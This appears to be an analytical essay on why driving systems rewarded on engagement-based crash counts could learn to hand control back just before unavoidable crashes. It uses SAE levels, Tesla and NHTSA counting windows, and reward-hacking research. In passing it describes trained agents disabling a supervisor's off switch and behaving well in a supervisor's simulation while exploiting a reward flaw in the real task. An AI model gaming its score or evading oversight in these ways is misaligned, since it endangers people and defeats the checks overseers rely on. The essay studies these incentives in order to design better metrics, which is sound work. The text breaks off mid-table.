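# Why a driving system scored only on crashes under its own control could learn to hand off unavoidable ones

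## Who is driving and whose crash it is

A car is travelling at 108 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway, with its driving system controlling the steering and speed. A lorry has stopped in the lane ahead, and traffic on both sides leaves no room to steer around it. One second before impact, the system sounds a chime and returns control to the driver. The car hits the lorry and a passenger dies. Someone then has to record the death in a table of fatal crashes, under either the driving system or the human driver.

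At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres every second, so a driver who gets the car back one second before impact is 30 metres from the lorry. Hard braking on a dry road slows the car by about 8 metres per second each second, so the car needs 56 metres to stop and the crash is already unavoidable. Full braking over those 30 metres would still cut the speed at impact to about 74 km/h and remove a little over half of the car's kinetic energy. Engineers call this mitigation, which means making a crash less severe without preventing it. A driver who needs a full second to reach the pedal achieves none of it. Two seconds before impact, when the system was in control and the lorry was 60 metres away, braking would have narrowly prevented the crash.

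The death could reasonably be counted against the system, which drove the car past the point where anyone could stop it, or against the driver, who had control at impact. Depending on the kind of system, the driver may also have had a duty to watch the road all along.

### Who has to act when the system cannot cope

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering-standards body SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The difference between levels that matters here is who has to act when the system cannot handle a situation.

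A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road. The driver must therefore supervise throughout and act at once when needed. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), is Level 2. Tesla classes it that way in *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety data for European regulators, and assigns the driver full responsibility for the driving task.

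At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person in the driver's seat need not watch. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a request to intervene, and that person has to respond. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. In one of its examples, a system that loses a radar sensor issues the request and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down.

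A Level 4 system has to cope by itself. If no human takes over, it brings the car to a stable stop, on the hard shoulder for example, and the people inside are passengers. It disengages only after it has reached such a stop or once a driver is already driving, and it may even delay a disengagement that a passenger requests. (Level 5 is Level 4 without restrictions on where the car can drive. Level 1 automates either steering or speed, and Level 0 neither.)

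The lorry scene best fits Level 2, where the driver is expected to be watching already. SAE International's description of a Level 2 system's role includes disengaging immediately when the driver requests it, but sets no minimum notice for disengagements that the system starts. A Level 3 system should give several seconds of notice rather than one second, but it could produce the scene if it worked badly. A Level 4 system working as described would not have handed over at all.

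SAE International's levels describe driving systems but impose no requirements on them. They refer to the roles a design expects people to play, whatever people do in practice. A driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver. That may well be the right way to allocate duties, but it doesn't establish who or what brought the car to within 30 metres of a lorry.

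### How the system's control can end

A disengagement is any end of the system's control, whoever causes it. Drivers often cause one by braking, turning the wheel or switching the system off. A handoff is a disengagement that the system starts, leaving control to a human. A takeover is when the human actually resumes control, which may happen well after the handoff or never. In the lorry scene, the handoff happens one second before impact, and there may be no takeover.

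Handoffs can have ordinary causes. In an example from SAE International, the camera for a steering feature fails, so the feature can no longer detect lane markings reliably. A malfunction message appears, the feature disengages and the driver must resume steering immediately. Drivers also often disengage a system themselves because they see trouble coming. Disengagement counts can include both kinds. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a Californian reporting rule that counted a disengagement whether the autonomous mode was deactivated or a safety driver took control. The paper adds that disengagements often prevent collisions, so a test fleet with cautious safety drivers can show fewer miles per disengagement and more miles per collision. A disengagement shortly before a crash is therefore weak evidence of anything until we know who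 started it and why.

Automatic emergency braking can stop or slow a car even after its driving system has disengaged. It detects an obstacle that the car is about to hit and applies the brakes. SAE International keeps it outside the levels, because it intervenes for a moment and does not drive, but cars at any level may have it. Tesla also lists it as an active safety feature separate from FSD (Supervised). In the lorry scene, strong emergency braking could achieve some or all of the mitigation that the driver was too late to provide, depending on the car. An investigator who finds that the car braked therefore cannot conclude that the driving system was engaged. At Levels 3 to 5 the separation is less clear, since SAE International counts the ability to avoid and mitigate crashes as part of the driving system's job.

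### Which deaths count

A fatality figure for a driving system is normally the number of deaths per distance driven. The distance is fairly easy to obtain because the car can log when the system is engaged. Deaths are harder to assign because control can change hands in the seconds before an impact. Whoever compiles the figure therefore needs an attribution rule, which determines which crashes count as the system's. There are three main kinds of attribution rule.

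The simplest rule counts a death if the system was engaged when the car hit something. A score built on this rule, called an engagement-based score, leaves out the death in the lorry scene. It also leaves out deaths in crashes where an alert driver brakes half a second before the collision, because braking ends the system's control. The rule would therefore miscount even if no system ever started a handoff.

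Another kind of rule counts a crash if the system was in control within a set number of seconds before impact. Tesla's counting window is five seconds, according to the company's wording as given in InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021*. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, uses a thirty-second window in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), under which companies report such crashes to it.

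The broadest rule counts any crash of an equipped car, whoever was driving and whether or not the system was switched on. It leads to a whole-outcome score, which counts every death or crash of a trip regardless of who had control at impact, so a handoff cannot remove a crash from the score. But the score also includes crashes in which the system played no part, and if owners rarely use the system, it mostly measures human driving. NHTSA used to apply a similar rule in its chart of automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), selecting crashes by whether the car had such a system on board. It now selects them by the type of system engaged before the crash.

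Four versions of the lorry crash show how much the rules differ. The counting window in the table can be any length between one second and ten minutes.

| What happened before impact | Control at impact | Control within the window | Any crash of an equipped car |
|---|---|---|---|
| System stayed engaged throughout | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| System handed off one second before | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
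| Driver braked, ending the system's control, one second before | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Driver had switched the system off ten minutes before | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

None of these rules assigns blame. A crash can count against a driving system even if another motorist rammed its car from behind. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Koopman considers reporting crashes regardless of blame good practice for a primary claim about safety outcomes. The US reporting order covers deaths inside and outside the equipped car, and it treats the car as involved if its steering or braking contributed to a collision between others.

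Blame for a crash and the way it is counted differ most at Level 2. The driver must supervise the system before a handoff and do all the driving after it, so the handoff in the lorry scene does not transfer a duty that the system had carried alone. But if crashes are assigned only by who had control at impact, the handoff moves the death from the system's count to the driver's.

### How a score can shape behaviour

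So far, the problem affects only how crashes are counted. It also affects how cars behave once someone uses the score to train a system or to choose between systems.

One way to train a driving system is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error. The policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the system perceives into actions. For a car, the actions are steering, braking and accelerating, and they may also include handing control to the driver. The reward is the number that training is meant to maximise, and a penalty is a negative reward. Training proceeds in episodes, each a single run, such as a simulated trip that ends at the destination or in a crash. The learning algorithm runs the policy, adds up the episode's rewards and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to higher totals become more likely. It repeats this,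 perhaps millions of times. The policy receives no reward or penalty for anything that happens after an episode ends, so where the designer ends the episode can matter as much as the size of the penalties.

Nothing in this procedure compares the reward with what the designer actually wanted. If the two differ, a better learning algorithm only makes the policy better at the wrong thing. This is commonly called reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that defeats its purpose. In a standard example, a designer wants an agent to reach a goal and rewards it for progress along the way. The learned policy moves in circles, collects the progress reward on every lap and never arrives. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a function that somebody else got wrong. Their objection is fair, and it also applies to the lorry scene,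 where a policy can acquire a habit of badly timed handoffs just because the habit earned more reward in training, without any representation of blame, statistics or regulators.

Errors in driving rewards can be obvious. Knox and colleagues took nine reward functions from published research on reinforcement learning for driving and calculated the total each would give two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays safely parked. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher total. These functions came from research projects, not production cars, and one was for a racing video game, so the result doesn't show how common such errors are on the road. But it is a reason not to assume that a driving reward ranks outcomes sensibly just because competent people wrote it.

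A bad score creates the same pressure without reinforcement learning. Engineers who test ten versions of their software and ship the one with the fewest counted deaths are also optimising, only more slowly. Knox and colleagues accordingly treat reward design as part of the wider problem of designing performance metrics that people or algorithms optimise.

People take four positions on the lorry scene, some of which are compatible. The first is that an engagement-based score rewards the handoff. The policy is penalised if it stays in control of an unavoidable crash but not if it hands the car back just before impact, so training on that score should push it towards handing back. A common reply is that counting windows already remove this incentive, because a crash one second after a handoff still counts against the system. Others defend the handoff itself, arguing that a system that cannot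 cope ought to return control to the human, so a disengagement before a crash means the system is working as designed. The fourth position is that no driving system has been found to have learned to time its handoffs to a score, and that the evidence people cite, including the US investigation of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, has more ordinary explanations.

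## The case that the score itself rewards a handoff

An engagement-based score rewards a handoff if a policy can expect to score more by handing the car back than by driving on. Suppose the policy earns one point for every kilometre it drives and loses a fixed number of points for every death in a crash that happens while the system is engaged. Handing control to the driver is one of the actions it can choose. The handoff carries no penalty of its own, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the score. (A counting window relaxes this last assumption.)

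### What each choice is worth

Let s be the situation the car is in at a given moment. Four quantities matter in s:

- D_stay is the expected number of deaths if the system drives on as well as it can.
- D_hand is the expected number of deaths if it hands off now.
- G is the reward it would still expect to earn by driving on.
- λ (lambda) is the penalty per death.

An expected number of deaths is an average over everything that might happen next, so a crash with a one-in-five chance of killing one person contributes 0.2 deaths.

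Driving on is worth G − λ·D_stay. A handoff is worth 0, because the policy neither earns nor loses anything after it. A policy that maximises the score therefore hands off whenever

λ·D_stay > G.

A handoff saves lives under a different condition, which is

D_hand < D_stay.

D_hand appears nowhere in the first condition. The score comes out the same whether the driver is alert and stops the car or is asleep and hits the lorry at full speed. So the two conditions can agree or disagree:

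| | λ·D_stay is more than G | λ·D_stay is less than G |
|---|---|---|
| Handing off would save lives | Policy hands off, and lives are saved | Policy drives on, and lives are lost |
| Handing off would cost lives | Policy hands off, and lives are lost | Policy drives on, and lives are saved |

The score can encourage too few handoffs as well as too many. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points per death, and fog comes down with 20 km to go. Over the rest of the trip, the system would cause 0.0001 expected deaths, and a human driver would cause a tenth as many. By driving on, the system loses one point in expected penalties and earns 20, so it keeps control when it should hand off. In the lorry scene, it makes the opposite error and hands off when it should keep control.

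If a designer makes the handoff a terminal condition and adds no penalty for what follows, the value after the handoff is 0. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes a value of zero after termination as standard practice, and points out that it makes endings look too good whenever the rewards are negative. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, describes terminal conditions that mark a completed task or a failure due to violations, and notes that they influence the agent's estimates of future reward.

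### Why the reward for driving on matters

Only G, the reward for finishing the trip, favours keeping control over handing off. On an ordinary stretch of motorway, with 20 km to go and a risk of 2 deaths per billion kilometres, G is 20 points and the expected penalty is 0.0004, so the policy scores higher by driving on.

One second before the car hits the lorry, G is very small. The trip will end in 30 metres whatever the system does, so driving on can earn only another 0.03 points. If the crash kills one person one time in five even with full braking, the expected penalty for staying in control is 2,000 points. A much smaller penalty would still favour a handoff. The policy would stay in control only if the designer set the penalty for a death below 0.15 points, which is the reward for driving 150 metres.

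So far the choice has been final, but a policy that drives on can usually still hand off a moment later. This matters when a crash is not yet certain. Suppose the system has a 90% chance of stopping in time, and a failure would again mean 0.2 expected deaths. If it had to make a final choice now, driving on would bring an expected reward of 18 points and an expected penalty of 200, so handing off would score higher. But it can brake now and hand off only if the braking fails, which keeps the full 18 points. The policy with the best score therefore tries to avoid the crash first and hands off only once that has failed, which is why the effect concentrates on unavoidable crashes.

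After that point, the policy gains little by waiting. Another second of driving earns 0.03 points, while being in control at impact loses 2,000, so even a 1 in 60,000 chance of misjudging the moment of impact outweighs the extra second. On this argument, handoffs should come soon after a crash becomes unavoidable, and not necessarily in the final instant. In the lorry scene, that would be a little under two seconds before impact, when the lorry is 56 metres away. If the policy is about to hand off an unavoidable crash, the score also gives it no reason to brake to make the crash less severe, and its only reason not to brake is the few metres of reward it would lose.

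If a designer gives no reward for driving, G is always 0, so any risk of death makes a handoff the better choice. Every car on a public road carries some risk, so the policy would hand off at once, or never engage if it had that option.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. By "death" they mean the end of all interaction between the agent and its environment, not a road death, and they show that it has a value of zero. If all rewards are zero or positive, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end the interaction, provided some action has a value other than zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead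 of 0 to 1, is enough to switch the agent from the first behaviour to the second. Adding or subtracting a constant normally leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but here it matters because the constant applies only while the interaction lasts.

No computer could run the agent in these proofs, but the same bias appears in ordinary learning algorithms. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes one with three states. An agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode early. In one version every step gives a reward of +1, and in the other every step gives −1. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well when the reward is −1 and badly when it is +1, for reasons unrelated to how well it has learned.

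*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found the bias in trained agents. The agents' reward was learned from demonstrations, and the experiments varied only whether it was positive, negative or a mixture. With positive rewards, the agents never completed their tasks and every episode ran to the time limit. With negative rewards, they did well when completing the task was the only way to end the episode. In a task with several possible endings, however, they learned to take the nearest one, so they finished sooner and succeeded less often than agents trained on the mixture. These tasks were small and very different from motorway driving, but they involved the same trade-off between forgone reward and avoided penalty as the derivation.

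### A thousand unavoidable crashes

This example and its figures are invented. A fleet drives 100 billion kilometres with its system engaged and has 1,000 unavoidable crashes. If the system stays in control and brakes, 20% of these crashes kill someone. If it hands off one second before impact and nobody brakes, 50% do. Each fatal crash kills one person, and the fleet has no other deaths.

| | System stays and brakes | System hands off one second before impact |
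|---|---|---|
| Real deaths | 200 | 500 |
| Deaths the score counts | 200 | 0 |
| Engaged distance | 100 billion km | 100 billion km, less 30 km |
| Counted deaths per billion km | 2 | 0 |
| Real deaths per billion km | 2 | 5 |

The handoffs raise the real death toll from 200 to 500 but lower the counted toll from 200 to 0. Dividing counted deaths by engaged distance doesn't correct this. At 108 km/h, each handoff removes only the last 30 metres from that distance, or 30 km across all 1,000 crashes, so the fleet still gets credit for nearly all the kilometres it drove before them.

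A system scored on deaths per engaged kilometre can also lower its overall rate by handing back any stretch of road where the rate is above average. The last 30 metres before an unavoidable crash are an extreme case, at more than three billion times the average in this example. Handing back a stretch that is only somewhat worse than average, such as a wet junction at night, would also lower the rate, even if human drivers handled the junction worse than the system.

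The 50% figure doesn't affect the score, though it matters a great deal for the people in the cars. If drivers were alert enough to bring it down to 10%, the handoffs would save 100 lives. If emergency braking worked equally well after a handoff, the figure would stay at 20% and the handoffs would change only the statistics. The counted rate is zero in every case, so someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the handoffs killed 300 people or saved 100.

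*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a score and the true objective "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In this example, handing off ranks above staying in control under the score because it counts as 0 deaths instead of 200, but it ranks below staying under the true objective because 500 people die instead of 200.

Being hackable is, by itself, weak evidence against the score, because nearly every useful score is hackable somewhere. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, a score can be unhackable only if it or the true objective is constant. The derivation shows where this score goes wrong and by how much. Their paper also gives a rule of thumb, from an example about a cleaning robot, that leaving details out of a score is safe so long as the omitted details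 together matter less than any single detail that remains. The engagement-based score breaks this rule because it leaves out 500 deaths while registering an improvement of 200.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a stricter standard, which counts an optimised policy as reward hacking only if it does worse on the true objective than some baseline policy. In one of its examples, a learning algorithm controls some of the cars on a motorway and is rewarded for average speed. The cars learn to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps stand still, and the overall result is worse than typical human driving. If the baseline is the policy that stays and brakes, the handoffs in the invented example are reward hacking when 50% of the crashes are fatal, but not when alert drivers bring that down to 10%. This definition seems better for the lorry scene, because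 a handoff that raises the score and also saves lives isn't an abuse, even if it is well timed only by luck.

### What the formal work on incentives proves

The algebra shows how strong the incentive is in one situation. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to tell from a problem's structure whether an incentive can exist at all. The paper draws the problem as a diagram whose variables include the decision and the score, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. It defines an instrumental control incentive as one that exists when the agent's influence on a variable affects the score the agent can expect. It proves that a diagram allows such an incentive for a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the score.

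In a diagram of the lorry scene, the decision to hand off affects who has control at impact, which in turn affects the score. The policy can therefore have an incentive to change who is in control. The decision also affects how many people die after a handoff, but no arrow runs from those deaths to the score, so the theorem rules out any incentive to raise or lower their number. The deaths are a side effect, which Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave out of their definition.

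Another of their theorems concerns which information a policy has reason to use. Suppose the car has a camera that shows whether the driver is watching the road. The driver's attention affects D_hand, so a sensible system would check it before handing off. But if attention affects only deaths after the handoff, the theorem implies that at least one policy with the best possible score ignores the camera. If attentive drivers also tend to take over unprompted before a crash, their attention does affect the score and the result no longer holds. A system trained on this score might still learn to check on the driver for some other reason, but the score gives it no incentive to do so.

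The paper states two limits of these theorems. They cover a single decision, although choosing a whole policy can count as one. They also show whether a diagram leaves room for an incentive, but can't be used to compare the strength of two incentives. The diagram for an engagement-based score is the same with 20 km of motorway ahead as it is one second before a crash, and only the values of G and λ·D_stay differ.

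### No intention to deceive is needed

A policy could pick up the habit from ordinary trial and error. Suppose it meets the lorry scene in 100 simulated trips, with one second left. Its actions are still partly random, and in ten of the trips it happens to hand off. From that moment those ten trips score 0, and the other ninety average about −2,000. Training therefore makes the handoff more likely, and the policy ends up with no more than a link between a large, fast-approaching obstacle and one of its available actions. (Whether real training would meet enough such scenes is a matter for evidence.)

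Martin and colleagues similarly note that their idealised agent behaves as if the end of the interaction had a reward of zero, even though nothing in the agent explicitly represents that value. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews the literature on optimising a stand-in for what one wants. It summarises the shared finding that the gap between the two grows with optimisation pressure and "is a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent". So looking for a motive in the software is the wrong way to test the argument.

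The choice of learning algorithm can matter, however. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen action sometimes differs from the one carried out, for instance because a supervisor steps in. They prove that methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, favour policies that take the interventions into account. They also prove that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation, converges on the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. The proof assumes that training visits every combination of situation and action infinitely many times.

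The experiments agreed with the proofs. In one small grid world, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Evolution strategies produced agents that disabled the switch, while Q-learning produced agents that left it alone. In another test, a supervisor first simulated the agent's behaviour and aborted the real task if the agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning agents tried to exploit the flaw in the simulation too, so the supervisor aborted the real task. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies found a policy that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task.

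Q-learning would not remove the driving system's incentive to hand off, because a handoff is one of the policy's own actions and not something a supervisor does to it. Q-learning would assign the handoff a value of 0 and compare that with the value of driving on, as in the derivation. Langlois and Everitt add that Q-learning takes interventions into account if the designer records them as part of how the environment behaves.

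Their result does bear on takeovers that the driver starts. A system with no handoff action could still escape the penalty if it got the driver to grab the wheel, for example by swerving. Searching directly for the policy with the best total score could favour one that does this, because it judges each policy only by its total. Q-learning should not, provided training treats the takeover as an override of the policy's action. Langlois and Everitt did not test driving systems, so this is an inference from their proofs.

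### Choosing releases by the same figure

The same incentive arises when a company chooses which versions to release by their counted deaths. Skalse and colleagues' definition of optimisation covers this, since it includes any search that produces a series of candidate policies and tends to move towards those with higher scores. The result Langlois and Everitt prove for direct search also applies, because a ranking by total score depends only on each version's total, not on how the version reached it.

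Four releases of the invented system each face the same 1,000 unavoidable crashes. As before, 50% of the crashes after a handoff are fatal.

| Release | Fatal share when it stays and brakes | Share of crashes it hands off | Counted deaths | Real deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0% | 200 | 200 |
| B | 15% | 0% | 150 | 150 |
| C | 20% | 40% | 120 | 320 |
| D | 20% | 90% | 20 | 470 |

Release B has better brake control and saves 50 lives compared with A. A company that picks the release with the fewest counted deaths ships D, which kills more than three times as many people as B. D could hand off before crashes without anyone at the company having designed it to. Its software might treat sudden disagreement between two sensors as a fault and return control to the driver, and such disagreement might be common just before an impact. If the engineers then build the next generation from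 D, they keep this behavior and may strengthen it without noticing it.

The company's history could make the figure look trustworthy. If every release so far is like A and B, which never hand off before a crash, counted deaths and real deaths are identical. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a similar case for a model that generates text. Two acceptable outputs each appear 49% of the time, and the better one gets the higher reward. A third output appears only 2% of the time and is the worst of the three, but a spurious component in the reward gives it the highest score. The reward looks informative on ordinary outputs, but optimising it shifts the model towards the rare bad one.

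Tracking the correlation between the score and the true objective is one way to detect the change. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which concerns legal reasoning models, proposes doing this over a moving window, where a value near 1 is healthy and a drift towards 0 or below is a warning. Counted and real deaths correlate at about −0.9 across the four releases above. A company would need records of deaths after handoffs to calculate this, and if it had them, it would hardly need the engagement-based figure.

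Selection of this kind is not necessarily less harmful than reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared reinforcement learning with a method that generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Both eventually made results on the true objective worse by optimizing the stand-in score too far. For a given amount of change from the original model, reinforcement learning was slower both to improve results and to worsen them. These experiments used learned reward models rather than crash counts, so they show only that picking the best of several candidates can do real damage.

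The damage from choosing a model by an imperfect score depends on how large the score's errors can get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that when very large errors are common enough relative to differences in true quality, selecting more strictly by the score makes the true result worse. Release D fits that description, since better braking took 50 deaths off the count and handoffs took off 180.

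Companies use performance figures in release decisions. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a readiness review and approval based on metrics, which Waymo, a driverless car developer, then checks against performance in testing or deployment. But Waymo presents this as part of a broader process with several safety methods, and the pressure should be weaker wherever other measures can override the death count.

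Fatal crashes are also too rare for most companies to select on directly. At 2 deaths per billion kilometres, a test fleet that drives 10 million kilometres with each release would average 0.02 deaths per release. Almost every release would have zero deaths, so the company would learn little from comparing them. It would need records from a very large customer fleet, or a more frequent event such as crashes of any severity. It could also simulate as many unavoidable crashes as it liked. A simulator that stops counting at the handoff would then rank D first, with far less noise than road data.

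## The case that a counting window closes the gap

Tesla and NHTSA both count crashes that happen in the seconds after a driving system disengages, so under either rule the system gains nothing from the last-second handoff in the lorry scene. People who make this case conclude that the last section's argument applies to a score that nobody uses.

### Five seconds and thirty seconds

Tesla counts a collision as happening with FSD (Supervised) engaged if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. The company explains that drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take control. It adds that the rule captures crashes after a driver disengages the system, and also crashes "where the system aborts on its own shortly before impact". The second kind matches the lorry scene almost exactly, so Tesla has seen the problem, at least in how it counts crashes. The rule can also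 be applied without establishing whether the driver or the system ended the system's control.

The figures cover collisions, not deaths. A major collision fires an airbag or another single-use restraint. A minor one changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds without firing any. For January to October 2025, Tesla counted 382 major collisions in North America over about 3.1 billion kilometres with FSD (Supervised). Tesla says it spent several months auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, including checking which type of control each collision belonged to.

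NHTSA's window is six times as long. Its Third Amended Standing General Order requires companies to report a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, and if the crash met a severity threshold. A crash qualifies if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit, or an airbag goes off. For systems at Levels 3 to 5, a crash after which a vehicle needs towing also qualifies, and companies report many lesser crashes monthly. "Engaged" includes an attempt to switch the system on during those 30 seconds, even if the car rejected or aborted the attempt. A company that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

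This version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed several reporting duties (NHTSA, *Supporting Statements Part A*, 2026). Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, and a second company no longer has to report the same crash unless it has different information. The order kept the 30-second threshold, which NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) justifies by the time it takes to pass control between car and driver, and by mode confusion, where a driver is mistaken about whether the system is on. Changing the threshold would also make new reports harder to compare with old ones.

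The reporting duty runs for three years from 24 April 2025, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* describes an earlier plan to publish a proposal in November. The order was then due to expire in April 2026. In late May 2026, NHTSA still called the rulemaking planned and referred to a proposal only as something it might publish. It also said it would keep considering the 30-second threshold as it drafts the regulation, and invited data on it.

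### What each window applies to

NHTSA's window determines which crashes a company must report to the regulator, and Tesla's determines which collisions count toward its published rate. Neither determines the reward a policy receives in training. A company could report every crash that happens within 30 seconds of a handoff, publish a rate based on a five-second window and train its policy on a reward that stops at the handoff, and none of this would breach the order.

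NHTSA says its order gives early warning of possible defects and isn't meant for comparing systems. It doesn't collect the distance each fleet drives, so nobody can calculate a rate from the reports alone. Tesla says its five-second window is for calculating collision rates, and that in training, a neural network learns to imitate good human driving. If training doesn't use a crash count, a window would have no effect there. If it does, the designer has to build the window into the reward separately, which means simulating what the driver does after the handoff.

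Tesla's counting window probably helps most by influencing which software releases the company ships. A Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports that Musk and other Tesla leaders cite company statistics as proof that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. A company that relies this heavily on a figure has a reason to ship software that improves it, so it is much better if the figure includes crashes after an abort.

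Tesla's Safety Score, which rates how well an owner drives, leaves out the first few seconds after the system disengages. *Previous Safety Score Versions* describes a formula that excludes five seconds, and *Safety Score Beta* describes an exclusion of three. So Tesla does not treat those seconds as a fair sample of the owner's driving, which fits with counting crashes in them against the system.

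However, a counting window can't include a crash that the company never hears about. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which summarises its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, found crashes with the system engaged that Tesla had not learned of through the cars' data links. The link can fail where there is no mobile signal or where the crash damages the antenna. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Data can be missing whether or not the system handed off control, and this gap is widest for fatal crashes.

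### What a window does to the incentive

Let W be the length of the window in seconds, and let D_W be the expected number of deaths in crashes that happen within W seconds of a handoff. The score now charges the handoff for those deaths, so handing off is worth −λ·D_W instead of 0. Driving on is still worth G − λ·D_stay. The policy hands off whenever

λ·(D_stay − D_W) > G.

With no window, D_W is 0 and the condition is unchanged. If the window is long enough to include every death that could follow from the handoff, D_W equals D_hand. The policy then never gains from a handoff that leads to more deaths, because the left-hand side would be negative. It may still keep control when a handoff would reduce risk very slightly, since finishing the trip also earns points. At one second from the lorry, this bias amounts to three millionths of a death, which is negligible.

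A five-second window also corrects the score for the invented fleet. It counts all 500 deaths that follow the fleet's handoffs, against 200 if the system stays in control and brakes, so staying in control now scores better. If alert drivers reduced the deaths after a handoff to 100, handing off would score better, as it should. The window also corrects the ranking of the four releases. Release D now has 470 counted deaths instead of 20, so the company ships release B, which has 150.

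A modest change to the counting rule removes the worst behaviour in the example, without anyone having to inspect the software or guess why it handed off control. How much of the problem remains depends on how long before impact a policy can predict a crash. If the crash comes more than W seconds after the handoff, D_W is 0 again and there is no penalty.

### How long a crash can be unavoidable

A car travelling at speed v that slows at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which it would cover in v/(2a) seconds at a steady speed. If the obstacle is stationary and the car can only brake, it can no longer avoid the crash once the obstacle is less than v/(2a) seconds away.

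This gives 1.9 seconds at 108 km/h, assuming the same 8 m/s² braking as in the lorry scene. The table uses a slightly more cautious 7 m/s² for a dry road and lower values for roads with less grip.

| Speed | Dry road (a = 7 m/s²) | Slippery road (a = 3 m/s²) | Ice (a = 1.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.0 s | 2.3 s | 4.6 s |
| 108 km/h | 2.1 s | 5.0 s | 10.0 s |
| 130 km/h | 2.6 s | 6.0 s | 12.0 s |

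A five-second window is comfortably long enough on a dry road, but not on ice at 108 km/h, where the crash becomes unavoidable ten seconds before impact. That leaves the policy about five seconds to hand off a certain crash without it counting against its score. A thirty-second window covers every case in the table.

These times assume that nobody brakes after the handoff. A driver who brakes delays the impact, possibly until after the window ends. Braking to a standstill takes v/a seconds, twice the figure in the table, so that is the longest possible time from handoff to impact. For the dry road at 108 km/h it is 4.3 seconds, still inside Tesla's window, but on ice it is 20 seconds. The crashes that braking delays most are also the mildest, because the car has lost most of its speed by the time it hits.

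The formula leaves out steering, which often prevents a crash that braking can't. Moving a car two metres sideways takes about 0.8 seconds on the dry road and 1.6 seconds on the ice, at any speed, not counting the time needed to turn the wheel and straighten up again. Where there is room to steer, a crash becomes unavoidable later than the table shows, so a short window covers more. If the lorry were driving ahead at 20 metres per second, only the difference in speed would matter, and braking on a dry road could prevent a crash until 0.7 seconds before impact. With an oncoming car, braking alone may not prevent a crash at any distance. If the system overestimates how much grip it has, it may not detect that a crash is unavoidable until the window has already opened.

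In one part of its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA examined 446 crashes in detail and classed 53 as a loss of control on a road with little traction, such as a wet one. Those cars generally left their lane almost as soon as they lost grip, and often hit a barrier, so a five-second window would probably cover most such crashes. A ten-second slide towards something in plain view is much less common, so the ice calculation shows that a five-second window can fail, but not that it often does.

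### Handing off a crash that may never happen

A more common gap involves risks that the system can see before the window opens but whose outcome is decided only inside it. Suppose the car is six seconds from a slip road, where a lorry may pull out. However carefully the system drives, there is a 2% chance that the lorry pulls out too late for any manoeuvre to help, and the resulting crash would cause 0.2 deaths on average. The trip has 20 km left, and the penalty is again 10,000 points per death.

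| Policy's choice | Score with no window | Score with a five-second window |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on and keep control whatever happens | −20.4 | −20.4 |
| Drive on and hand off if the lorry pulls out | 19.6 | −20.4 or worse, unless the driver does better than the system |
| Hand off now, six seconds ahead | 0 | 0 |

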